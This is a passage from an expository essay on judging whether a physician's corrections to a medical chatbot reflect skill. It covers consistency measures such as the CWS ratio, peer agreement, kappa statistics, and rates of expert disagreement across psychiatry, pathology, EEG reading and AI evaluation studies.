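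Nurses, auditors and physicians show skill in some of their tasks and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap, although the two questions draw on much of the same knowledge. Neither the professional nor an onlooker can easily tell where the skill stops. The experts Klein studied, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seemed better at this than Kahneman's, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes.

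For a developer, "is she an expert?" is therefore too broad a question, because Premise 1, that her corrections reflect skill more than idiosyncrasy, could be true of her corrections about side effects but not of those about tone.

### What the physician could have learned from her patients

Suppose the expert changes an answer because the starting dose it recommends would make an elderly patient dizzy. She learned this from her own patients, who either call to complain within days or weeks of starting the drug or don't. The effect comes soon after the cause, and she has seen the sequence hundreds of times.

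Her belief that the drug prevents heart attacks is different, even though it concerns the same drug and patients, because her twenty years of experience add almost nothing to what she read in the trials. Going by the pooled trials of 2025, about 92 in every 100 such patients would have done well on the drug, and about as many would have done well without it. A physician who prescribed it to all of them could naturally have credited the drug for the good outcomes. She had no untreated patients to compare them with, and even with some, she could never have detected so small a difference in one practice.

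Other corrections rest on a professional norm, such as the expert's rule that patients should ask the prescriber before stopping a heart drug. These count as skill if the norm is defensible, which the developer can check against written guidelines without knowing how her patients fared. When she shortens an answer or makes it warmer, she may be drawing on years of watching patients react in person, but she never learns whether the person who typed the question understood the reply or acted on it.

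Correcting text is also a different task from treating patients, because a physician correcting a chatbot has only the patient's own written description. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate list of the features in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, probably because it interfered with their usual way of looking.

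Judging other people's work may also take a separate skill. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* reports that expertise made people more accurate at judging high-level competitions but less accurate at judging low-level ones, and that experts rated more harshly than novices. If something similar happens with chatbot answers, a specialist could be good at choosing between two strong answers but bad at choosing between two weak ones.

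She also doesn't get better at this just by making more corrections. Five thousand corrections give her a lot of practice, but no feedback unless she learns what happened to the patients. She even risks repeating the typhoid doctor's mistake. If the developer retrains the chatbot on her corrections, its answers will start to match her preferences, and she may take that as evidence that her preferences were right.

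### Consistency, and the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio

Kahneman and Klein's conditions identify the tasks on which the expert could have become skilled. They don't show that she did, since people learn at different rates and some never learn. The developer has to look at her judgments to find out.

The simplest test is to give the expert the same case twice. If she contradicts herself, she was wrong at least once. The correlation between her first and second scores also limits how accurate she can be. If it is 0.64, and her errors on the two occasions are independent, her scores can't correlate with any outcome by more than √0.64, or 0.8. But a high correlation between her scores doesn't guarantee any accuracy. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions are unrelated to what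 happens.

A rater can also be consistent by giving every answer a 5. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) ratio closes that loophole by requiring her to treat different answers differently. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, define it as

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

where discrimination is the variance between cases and inconsistency is the variance between repeated judgments of the same case. Analysts usually compute both as mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of independent deviations.

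Say the physician scores three answers twice and gives them 9 and 7, 6 and 4, and 3 and 1. The averages are 8, 5 and 2, and the overall average is 5. The three averages differ from it by 3, 0 and −3, so their squared deviations add up to 18. Multiplying by two scores per answer and dividing by 3 − 1 gives a discrimination of 18. Each of the six scores is one point from its own answer's average, so the squared deviations add up to 6. Dividing by 3, because each answer contributes one independent deviation, gives an inconsistency of 2. Her CWS is 18 / 2 = 9. A colleague who is equally inconsistent but whose averages are 6, 5 and 4 has a discrimination of 2 and a CWS of 1, which means he distinguishes different answers no better than two readings of the same one.

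If she had the scale upside down and gave the worst answer 9 and 7 and the best 3 and 1, her CWS would still be 9. A rater who scored answers only by word count would give the same answer the same score every time, so the ratio would be infinite. Weiss and colleagues describe a high CWS as necessary for good judgment but not sufficient, and warn that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also get a high CWS.

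Weiss and colleagues tested CWS on tasks with known right answers. Twenty students did hard mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target. The rankings by CWS and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, which is respectable for an index that doesn't use the right answers. In the arithmetic task, however, the CWS ranking correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with a ranking by how well each student's answers correlated with the correct ones. That measure misses consistent errors, such as always being 20 too high, and a physician's stable bias is that kind of error. The main worry with the physician is tracking the wrong thing, which the students and golfers had no reason to do because they knew exactly what they were aiming at.

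The choice of cases matters too. If the test questions come from patients who differ only in how well their hearts pump after a heart attack, a physician who recommends beta-blockers to all of them will get a low CWS. That would be a useful warning, but the developer would already have to know that this difference should change the advice.

### Agreement with other experts

In the same two experiments, closeness to the group's average answer predicted accuracy better than CWS did, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement with peers is a necessary condition of expertise. If two pathologists look at the same slide and report different diseases, at least one of them is wrong. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) also requires consensus with others, along with consistency with oneself.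 It compared wine judging with six other fields, including medicine, auditing and weather forecasting, and found that in all seven, judges agreed more with their own earlier judgments than with one another. Experts therefore seem to differ from one another in stable ways, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is skill that colleagues lack.

Einhorn also distinguished agreement "in fact", where experts reach the same decision, from agreement "in principle", where they use the same information and weigh it the same way. Two physicians may both want the chatbot to tell the heart patient to keep taking his drug, one because she thinks it saves lives and the other because he objects to a chatbot overruling a prescription. They will disagree about a patient who has no prescription yet.

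Weiss and colleagues object that people may simply agree on poor answers. In a later chapter, Shanteau adds that disagreement among experts perplexes decision researchers, although earlier thinkers often regarded it as necessary. Still, many developers already depend on agreement without noticing, because they hire experts on reputation. Researchers in Klein's tradition similarly consider a fire captain an expert if colleagues think the fire would have spread less with him in charge. Those in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare experts with the best available formula, and a physician whom colleagues consider an expert could easily do worse than the formula.

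Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, turned agreement into a practical way of finding good judges. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. Suppose the physician is right with probability *p* and a colleague with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They make the same decision if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected share of cases on which they agree is

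similarity = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A physician who is right 90 percent of the time agrees with a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time on 74 percent of cases, while a physician who is right 70 percent of the time agrees with that colleague on 62 percent. The more accurate physician agrees more often whenever the colleague is right more than half the time. If the colleague is right only 40 percent of the time, the more accurate physician agrees less often, on 42 percent of cases compared with 46 percent. Since the developer may not know how accurate any one colleague is, Kurvers et al. average each person's agreement with everyone else in the pool.

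They then checked the method on four sets of decisions for which the truth was known.

| Decisions | Judges | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

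About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify good judges reliably, even in pools of three. The method worked because the best judges made similar decisions, whereas poor judges erred in different ways. For a developer who can get two more physicians to answer thirty yes-or-no questions, this is probably the best simple test available. It is much less useful for open-ended edits, where "the same decision" has no obvious meaning.

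The test also fails where a better expert would be most valuable. When most of the judges were wrong about a case, similarity no longer identified the people who were right. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found a related pattern in 40 panels of experts who had estimated quantities with known true values. Each expert gave a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. Experts whose ranges tended to succeed and fail on the same questions as their colleagues' were the better ones in panels that were accurate overall, but the worse ones in inaccurate panels. Across all 40 panels, the relationship averaged out to about zero. Cooke's measure of agreement uses the true values, so a developer couldn't calculate it beforehand, but with either measure one has to know whether the field is right to tell whether agreement is a sign of skill.

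### The consistent expert who is wrong and the dissenter who is right

Two good test cases for these methods are an expert who gives the same wrong answer every time and an expert who is right while her colleagues are wrong. The first may be alone in her mistake, like the astrologer among scientists, or share it with most of her profession, like the physician who trusted beta-blockers in 2024.

| Test | Wrong every time, colleagues disagree | Wrong every time, colleagues agree | Right every time, colleagues disagree |
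|---|---|---|---|
| Same case twice | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| CWS ratio | Passes if she separates cases | Passes if she separates cases | Passes if she separates cases |
| Agreement with peers | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Similarity of decisions | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The two tests that need only an expert's own judgments give the same result in every column, so they can't distinguish these experts from one another. Comparing her judgments with her colleagues' identifies the lone crank but misses the mistake that the physician shares with her profession. It also gives the same result for the dissenter as for the crank.

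How much the dissent should count against her depends on how independent her colleagues are. Assume that every physician is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that both answers were equally likely to begin with. If one colleague disagrees with her, each has a 50 percent chance of being right. If two disagree and reached their views independently, her chance is

0.8 × 0.2² / (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.20

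With three colleagues, it is 6 percent. But if all three based their view on the same old trials and would always give the same answer, they count as one colleague, and her chance goes back up to 50 percent.

Shared errors can distort a whole record of decisions in the same way. If the colleagues give identical answers on 100 cases and are right on 90, a dissenter who is right on all 100 agrees with them 90 percent of the time. A follower who shares their ten errors and adds five of his own agrees with them 95 percent of the time, so he looks like the better judge, though he is right on only 85 cases. If the colleagues had made their errors independently, the formula would have given the dissenter a similarity of 0.90 and the follower 0.78. Decisions in the four datasets were only moderately correlated, which helps explain why the method did so well there.

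Stories about vindicated mavericks make lone dissent look more promising than it is. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) examines the first ten names on a viral list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed before evidence proved them right, and finds the list mostly unimpressive. Without further information, a developer should usually expect its physician to be wrong when she disagrees with several independent colleagues.

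Further information is sometimes available, though. The neonatal nurses relied on a few signs that contradicted what doctors knew from adults, so anyone grading them against textbooks would have marked them down. But blood tests supplied the outcomes, and researchers later confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital. A dissenter may also have a reason that others can check. A physician who doubted beta-blockers in 2024 could have pointed out that the supporting trials predated modern treatment. This was true and easy to verify, although it didn't prove that the drug had stopped working. Kurvers and colleagues also mention asking each judge to predict the others' answers, then looking for answers that are more popular than predicted. This can identify a correct minority view, but it again requires more than one expert.

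### What her record can establish on its own

If the developer has only the physician's own corrections, it is much easier to find evidence against premise 1 than for it. Frequent reversals on repeated cases would show that a lot of what she adds is noise. A low CWS on a set of answers that clearly differ in quality would show that she isn't picking up the differences. Good results on both would show only that she, like the length-counting rater, has a stable standard and uses it to tell answers apart.

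The developer can then use her history to decide which parts of that standard to trust. Where she has had years of quick, clear feedback, as with doses that make patients dizzy, a consistent record is decent evidence of skill because she could learn from that feedback. Consistency about long-term benefit is weak evidence because she has had little such feedback, so the developer should consult the trials instead. A guideline can settle whether she has a professional norm right. There may be no right answer about length and warmth, and the developer can adopt her taste as a product choice without calling it skill.

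Checking the physician's judgments against a few known outcomes would do more to separate skill from idiosyncrasy than any further analysis of her consistency. In the larger collection of expert panels that Cooke draws on, each panel answered an average of 14 questions from the experts' own field whose answers were known or later became known. In his 40 panels, picking the expert whose ranges were best calibrated on such questions gave an average error of 6.3 times the true value, while averaging everyone's best guesses gave an error of more than 23,000 times. The size of that gap means little, because a few very large misses dominate the second figure and Cooke measured both on the questions he used to pick the expert. Still, a developer could write a dozen such questions in an afternoon, using recent trials the physician hasn't read. Since an expert can be skilled at some tasks in a field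 and not others, the developer would need a separate dozen for each kind of correction it hopes to rely on.

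## How often experts disagree, profession by profession

Two pathologists almost always both recognise an invasive breast cancer, while two psychiatrists who interview the same patient often disagree about whether he is depressed. A developer who knows how often experts in a field disagree can tell whether a colleague's objection to the physician's correction is a reason to doubt her judgment or is normal for that kind of question.

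### What researchers asked the experts to do

In field trials for the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, eleven academic centres had two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), neither clinician knew the patient's earlier diagnoses, and both interviewed as they would in ordinary practice. The centres also included patients with several disorders at once, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

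Comparing pathologists is simpler, because they can all read the same slides. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* highlights one American test for its size. In it, 115 pathologists each sorted 60 breast biopsies into benign, atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer-like cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The reference answers came from three leading specialists, who all agreed on 75 percent of the slides before meeting to settle the rest.

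Neurologists read electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020), eight specialists voted on whether each of 13,262 brief waves was a sign of epilepsy. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), thirty specialists sorted ten-second stretches of EEG into six categories.

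Outside medicine, *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same risks separately. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compares how often American immigration judges at the same court granted asylum to people of the same nationality. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of an experiment in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees.

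Three projects have measured agreement on AI outputs or AI research. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of health advice, had physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used pairs of proposals for AI safety research.

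| Field | Judgment | Who was compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | Dementia or not | Two clinicians per patient | Kappa 0.78 | *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* |
| Psychiatry | Post-traumatic stress disorder or not | Two clinicians per patient | Kappa 0.67 | *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* |
| Psychiatry | Major depression or not | Two clinicians per patient | Kappa 0.28 | *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* |
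| Breast pathology | Which of four categories | 115 pathologists with a panel of three | 75% agreement | *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* |
| EEG | Epileptic wave or not | 8 specialists, in pairs | 72% agreement, kappa 0.49 | Jing and colleagues, 2020 |
| EEG | Which of six patterns | 30 specialists, in pairs | 52% agreement, kappa 0.42 | Jing and colleagues, 2023 |
| Insurance | Size of a premium | Pairs of underwriters | Median difference of 55% | Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein |
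| Asylum | Grant or refuse | Two judges far apart at one court | Granted 5% and 88% | Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag |
| Peer review | Accept or reject a paper | Two committees per paper | 77% agreement | Beygelzimer and colleagues |
| AI health advice | Criterion met or not | Pairs of physicians | Roughly 55–75% agreement | Arora and colleagues |
| AI office work | Which piece of work is better | Pairs of professionals | 71% agreement | Patwardhan and colleagues |
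| AI safety research | Which proposal is better | People with expert labels | 77% agreement (estimate) | Baig, Joren and Benton |

The insurance figure is the gap between two premiums divided by their average. If one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700, the figure is $7,200 / $13,100, or 55 percent. Executives at the company had expected it to be nearer 10 percent. The asylum figures come from two judges in Miami ruling on claims by Colombians. If the two received similar claims, they would have decided at least 83 of every 100 differently, but they are an extreme pair, and most judges differ less.

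Agreement also varies within a profession. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic had a kappa of 0.73 for bipolar I disorder, while those at a centre in San Antonio had 0.27 using the same criteria. For mild neurocognitive disorder, a less severe decline than dementia, the Mayo Clinic had 0.76 and the University of California, Los Angeles had 0.18. A developer therefore can't assume that a published figure for psychiatry will hold for its own two psychiatrists.

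### Why 90 percent agreement can mean a low kappa

Kappa's weakness with rare verdicts matters most in safety checks. Suppose the physician and a colleague each check 100 chatbot answers for dangerous advice, and each flags six.

| | Colleague flags | Colleague passes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician flags | 1 | 5 |
| Physician passes | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 answers. But two people who each flagged 6 percent of answers at random would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872 of them, so

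kappa = (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

Nearly all the agreement between the physician and the colleague is on answers that neither had reason to flag. They hardly agree on the answers that matter to the developer, since the colleague passed five of the six that the physician flagged.

The same 90 percent agreement can also produce a high kappa. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people had a diagnostic interview twice. For major depression, 37 were negative both times, 17 were positive both times and 6 got different results, which gives 90 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.77. For social anxiety disorder, only 4 were positive both times and 12 got different results. Agreement was 80 percent, but kappa was only 0.29.

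For the same reason, the two 77 percent figures in the first table are not equivalent. A random choice between two safety proposals is right half the time, so 77 percent is (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54 on kappa's scale. If each NeurIPS committee accepts a quarter of papers, chance agreement is 62.5 percent, so 77 percent gives a kappa of only 0.39.

Some researchers use a different correction for chance, Gwet's AC1, which treats chance agreement as small when one verdict is rare. For two possible verdicts, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases given one of them, averaged across the raters. For the hundred chatbot answers, that is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.89. The same two physicians' agreement would therefore look very poor by kappa but excellent by AC1. The 2020 EEG study reported Gwet's statistic under the name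 kappa, so its 0.49 isn't strictly comparable with the psychiatric figures.

The labels for these numbers don't help much either, because they differ between studies. A kappa of 0.42 is "good" in the DSM-5 trials, "moderate" in the 2023 EEG study, and "weak" on the scale in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023).

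Second-hand figures need care. Sylolypavan and colleagues write that psychiatrists agreed on major depression only 4 to 15 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. This can't be a rate of agreement, because two clinicians who diagnose the same share of patients agree at least half the time by chance, and a positive kappa means they agreed more often than chance. At the Houston centre, where kappa was 0.25 and 36 percent of patients had the diagnosis, the two clinicians would have agreed on about 65 percent of patients. The 4 to 15 percent may be the share of patients whom both clinicians diagnosed with depression.

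Agreement also depends on how broad the question is. The eight EEG specialists in the 2020 study agreed 72 percent of the time when judging single waves (kappa 0.49) and 81 percent of the time on whether a whole recording contained any epileptic waves (kappa 0.69). Similarly, two physicians may agree that a chatbot's answer is unsafe but mark different sentences as the problem. A developer can accept that disagreement when deciding only whether to block the answer, but not when training a model on the physicians' edits.

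### Samples chosen for difficulty

The breast pathologists' 75 percent agreement with the panel comes from an unusually hard set of slides. Atypia made up 30 percent of the test slides but makes up only 4 to 10 percent of ordinary biopsies. The pathologists did worst on atypia, matching the panel on 48 percent of those slides, compared with 96 percent for invasive cancer. With the mix of biopsies that American women in their fifties have, the same pathologists would match the panel about 92 percent of the time.

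*Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* compares how often pathologists misread benign lesions as DCIS in different kinds of studies. The rate was between 0 and 3.2 percent in studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples. It reached 9.6 percent in studies that deliberately included more difficult cases, and 34.5 percent in studies of slides sent for a second opinion. Researchers have good reason to choose hard cases, because they learn little from easy ones about where experts differ. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen breast specialists reviewed ten biopsies chosen because local colleagues had failed to agree on them. Such a sample is not suitable for estimating how often pathologists disagree in routine work.

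The same thing happens when a developer asks one of the physician's colleagues to review only the answers she corrected. Those are likely to include most of the borderline cases, so the colleague will disagree with her more often than on a random batch. The developer can use this sample to judge her corrections, but not to estimate how often two physicians agree about the chatbot.

### Slips, missing information, unclear categories and different standards

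A disagreement rate doesn't show what to do about the disagreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues, who studied labels from eleven intensive-care consultants, list four sources of inconsistency: insufficient information, insufficient expertise, human error and subjectivity. They count unclear guidelines as insufficient information, but a developer should treat the two separately, because getting a patient's test results won't fix a badly written guideline. If we also assume that the experts are competent, the remaining causes are human error, insufficient information, unclear guidelines and subjectivity.

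A slip is a mistake an expert would withdraw if she looked again, so we can test for slips by asking her again. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, showed nine EEG specialists the same 200 candidate waves twice, at least 30 days apart, without telling them the waves would be the same. All but one gave largely the same verdicts both times, yet agreement between specialists was only 0.48 on Gwet's measure, so slips can't have been the main reason they differed.

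Slips or other passing influences may matter more in harder tasks. In *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation*, six epilepsy specialists marked where seizures began in the brain. On average, specialists agreed only slightly more with themselves across two attempts (kappa 0.56) than with one another (0.47). However, the two attempts used recordings with different numbers of electrodes, so some of the changes may have been sensible responses to different information.

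When information is missing, experts fill the gap with different guesses. Muscle activity can hide the brain's signals on an EEG, and *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* reports how this affected four specialists looking for epileptic activity in critically ill patients. Their kappa was 0.10 on the raw recordings and 0.26 after software had removed muscle interference, an improvement that could have been chance. On recordings made while a drug kept the patients' muscles still, kappa was 0.51, and the specialists found 72 percent of the convincing epileptic activity, up from 41 percent in the raw recordings. Better recordings were enough to make the specialists agree more, with no change in their training.

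Chatbot answers leave a lot of room for such guesses. The man who asks about his beta-blocker says his heart pumps normally, but he may have an irregular heartbeat or high blood pressure that he doesn't mention, and either could be a separate reason to take the drug. One physician may assume he has neither, while the other allows for both. The developer can add the missing facts to the question and have both physicians judge the answer again. If they now agree, the best correction to the original answer was probably to have the chatbot ask the man about his other conditions.

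Categories are unclear when experts see the same thing but can't tell from the definitions what to call it. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters used written criteria to look for prolonged seizures without convulsions and disagreed on 107 of 469 recordings. A third of those disagreements involved the criterion for rhythmic slow waves, and 29 percent were about whether activity was "fluctuating". Typically, one rater saw a fluctuating rhythm and the other saw slow waves with no regular form. From a breakdown like this, a guideline's developer can see which criteria to rewrite first.

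Psychiatric diagnosis has a similar problem with overlapping categories. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes how one clinician might diagnose a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms. Both diagnose post-traumatic stress but disagree about the other disorders, which would help explain why kappa was so much higher for post-traumatic stress than for depression. A guideline can always force agreement by ignoring whatever people disagree about. An earlier edition of the manual avoided much of this disagreement by having more severe diagnoses override milder ones, but later editions dropped many of those rules because they threw away useful information about patients.

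Rewriting a guideline often reduces disagreement less than its authors hope. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States graded DCIS from 425 women, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.50. Among those who used only the British guideline, kappa was 0.58, so agreement was somewhat better with a shared guideline, but most of the disagreement remained.

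Yuan and colleagues tested this remedy in their second round, where the specialists had to tick which of six published criteria each wave met before giving a verdict. Agreement was 0.47, compared with 0.48 without the checklist. All nine specialists already knew the criteria, and their agreement on most of them was only modest, so the checklist replaced one vague question with several. Ignoring the specialists' verdicts and requiring five ticks for a positive raised agreement on the more contested half of the waves to 0.60, from 0.28 with the recommended four. But a stricter rule makes positives rarer, which tends to raise Gwet's measure, so some of the increase may reflect the statistic rather than better agreement.

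Experts who have the same facts, understand the categories and have checked for slips can still disagree because they apply different standards. Sometimes they differ only in where they set the cut-off. The 2020 EEG study fitted one statistical model to all eight specialists, using features such as how steeply a wave rises and falls, and gave each specialist their own cut-off. The model reproduced their verdicts with a median accuracy of 80 percent, and fitting a separate model to each specialist did no better. The 2023 study reached much the same conclusion with thirty specialists. Most of the variation between them came from how they traded missed cases against false alarms, and little came from differences in expertise.

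This is fairly good news for a developer, who can remove such differences by asking for choices instead of scores, and then set one cut-off for the product as a matter of policy. Other differences in standards are harder to remove. For example, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot answers about mental health, and their agreement was low (ICCs below 0.30).

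### What discussion changed in diabetic retinopathy

Discussion can separate several of these causes at once, because experts have to explain what they saw. The best-known example in machine learning is the grading of diabetic retinopathy, a form of retinal damage, from photographs of the back of the eye. Google researchers had trained a program on grades from many ophthalmologists and used majority votes as the reference labels. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues instead had three retinal specialists grade each photograph separately and then discuss their differences until they agreed.

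The discussions changed some of the labels that a vote would have produced. In 36 percent of those changes, graders had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20 percent involved flaws in the image, and 16 percent involved misclassified haemorrhages. Most of the changes were made because someone had overlooked or misread a small mark that colleagues could point to, not because graders differed in medical philosophy.

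Majority votes don't reliably correct missed signs of disease, since a faint mark that one specialist misses is easy for the others to miss too. The majority vote of three general ophthalmologists caught only 84 percent of the moderate or worse cases identified by labels that specialists had agreed on through discussion. The team also used a small set of these labels to tune its program and gave it sharper images. Together, these changes raised the program's area under the curve, a measure of how well it ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, from 0.934 to 0.986. The design doesn't show how much each change contributed.

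Discussion among specialists had improved the labels, but it couldn't recover details missing from the photographs, which became the bigger obstacle when the program later reached clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* that the program rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had to take them in rooms that weren't dark enough.

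Experts who agree after a discussion haven't always corrected an error, because a junior colleague may give in to a senior one. A developer can guard against this by recording each expert's verdict beforehand and asking anyone who changes it to explain why. The reason might be a slip ("I missed the dose") or missing information ("I assumed he had high blood pressure"). If both experts understand each other's reasons and neither changes their verdict, they probably hold different standards.

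### The chance that a second expert rejects a correction

Overall agreement is the wrong figure for a developer worried about one particular correction. A correction is usually a minority verdict, because the physician leaves most answers alone. Suppose that she and her colleague each flag a share *p* of answers and have a kappa of κ. The probability that both flag the same answer is *p*² + κ*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the probability that the colleague flags an answer she has flagged, and subtracting that from 1 gives

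chance of rejection = (1 − κ)(1 − *p*)

In the example with 100 answers, this is 0.8865 × 0.94, or 83 percent, which matches the share of flags that the colleague passed, five in six.

The DSM-5 trials report both kappa and the share of patients with each diagnosis, so the formula works for them too. For breast biopsies, the figures below are the chance that the panel of three would have reached a different diagnosis, again for the mix of biopsies from American women in their fifties.

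| One expert's verdict | Chance that the second opinion differs |
|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 2% |
| Benign breast tissue without atypia | 3% |
| Dementia (Los Angeles) | 16% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (Houston) | 18% |
| DCIS | 30% |
| Alcohol use disorder (Houston) | 43% |
| Accepted paper at NeurIPS | About 50% |
| Major depression (Houston) | 48% |
| Atypia in breast tissue | 62% |

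The highest and lowest rates of agreement in the table come from the same pathologists looking at the same kind of slide. Agreement depends less on the profession than on whether the case is near a boundary between categories. A physician's corrections will probably vary in the same way, with few colleagues objecting when she fixes a tenfold dosing error and many objecting when she decides an answer is too alarming.

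Only some rejections have consequences. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* examined 93 cases in Nova Scotia in which a second hospital reviewed the pathology. In 10 (11 percent), cancer doctors agreed that the difference had a medium or high impact on treatment. But the impact ratings were also unreliable. Agreement between two medical oncologists who rated the impact separately had a weighted kappa of 0.36, and agreement between two radiation oncologists had a weighted kappa of 0.20.

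Experts can partly predict when a second opinion will differ. The 115 breast pathologists matched the panel on 82 percent of slides when they wanted no second opinion and on 63 percent when they wanted one. This fits the earlier finding that people are more confident in answers that more of their peers share. An expert's own doubts therefore give the developer an easy way to choose which corrections to send to a colleague. The colleague should judge the original answer before seeing the correction, because all of these rates come from independent judgments and a reviewer who sees a plausible edit may just approve it.

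If the physician and her colleague each flag 20 percent of the chatbot's answers, he would reject 24 percent of her flags at a kappa of 0.7 and 48 percent at a kappa of 0.4. For clear errors of fact, the 2 or 3 percent found for invasive cancer and benign tissue is a more realistic guide. For borderline calls about how strongly to warn a patient, the developer should expect a second competent physician to reject around half of the first physician's corrections.

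## When competent experts hold different standards

A second physician may reject a borderline correction without either physician having made a mistake. They may have the same facts but differ about what a chatbot should prioritize. Premise 2 of the argument for relying on one expert requires a good reason to follow that expert over others who disagree in this way. The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from psychiatry.

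### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages like those people send to chatbots about suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and other problems. Four language models answered each one. Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. They then separately scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer.

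| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A's average | Psychiatrist B's average | Psychiatrist C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
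| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor on the scale the study used, and every factor is well below that. Much of the disagreement ran in one direction, with A scoring higher than C in 52 percent of comparisons and lower in 15 percent. The widest gap was on boundaries, which covers whether the chatbot makes its limits clear and recommends professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

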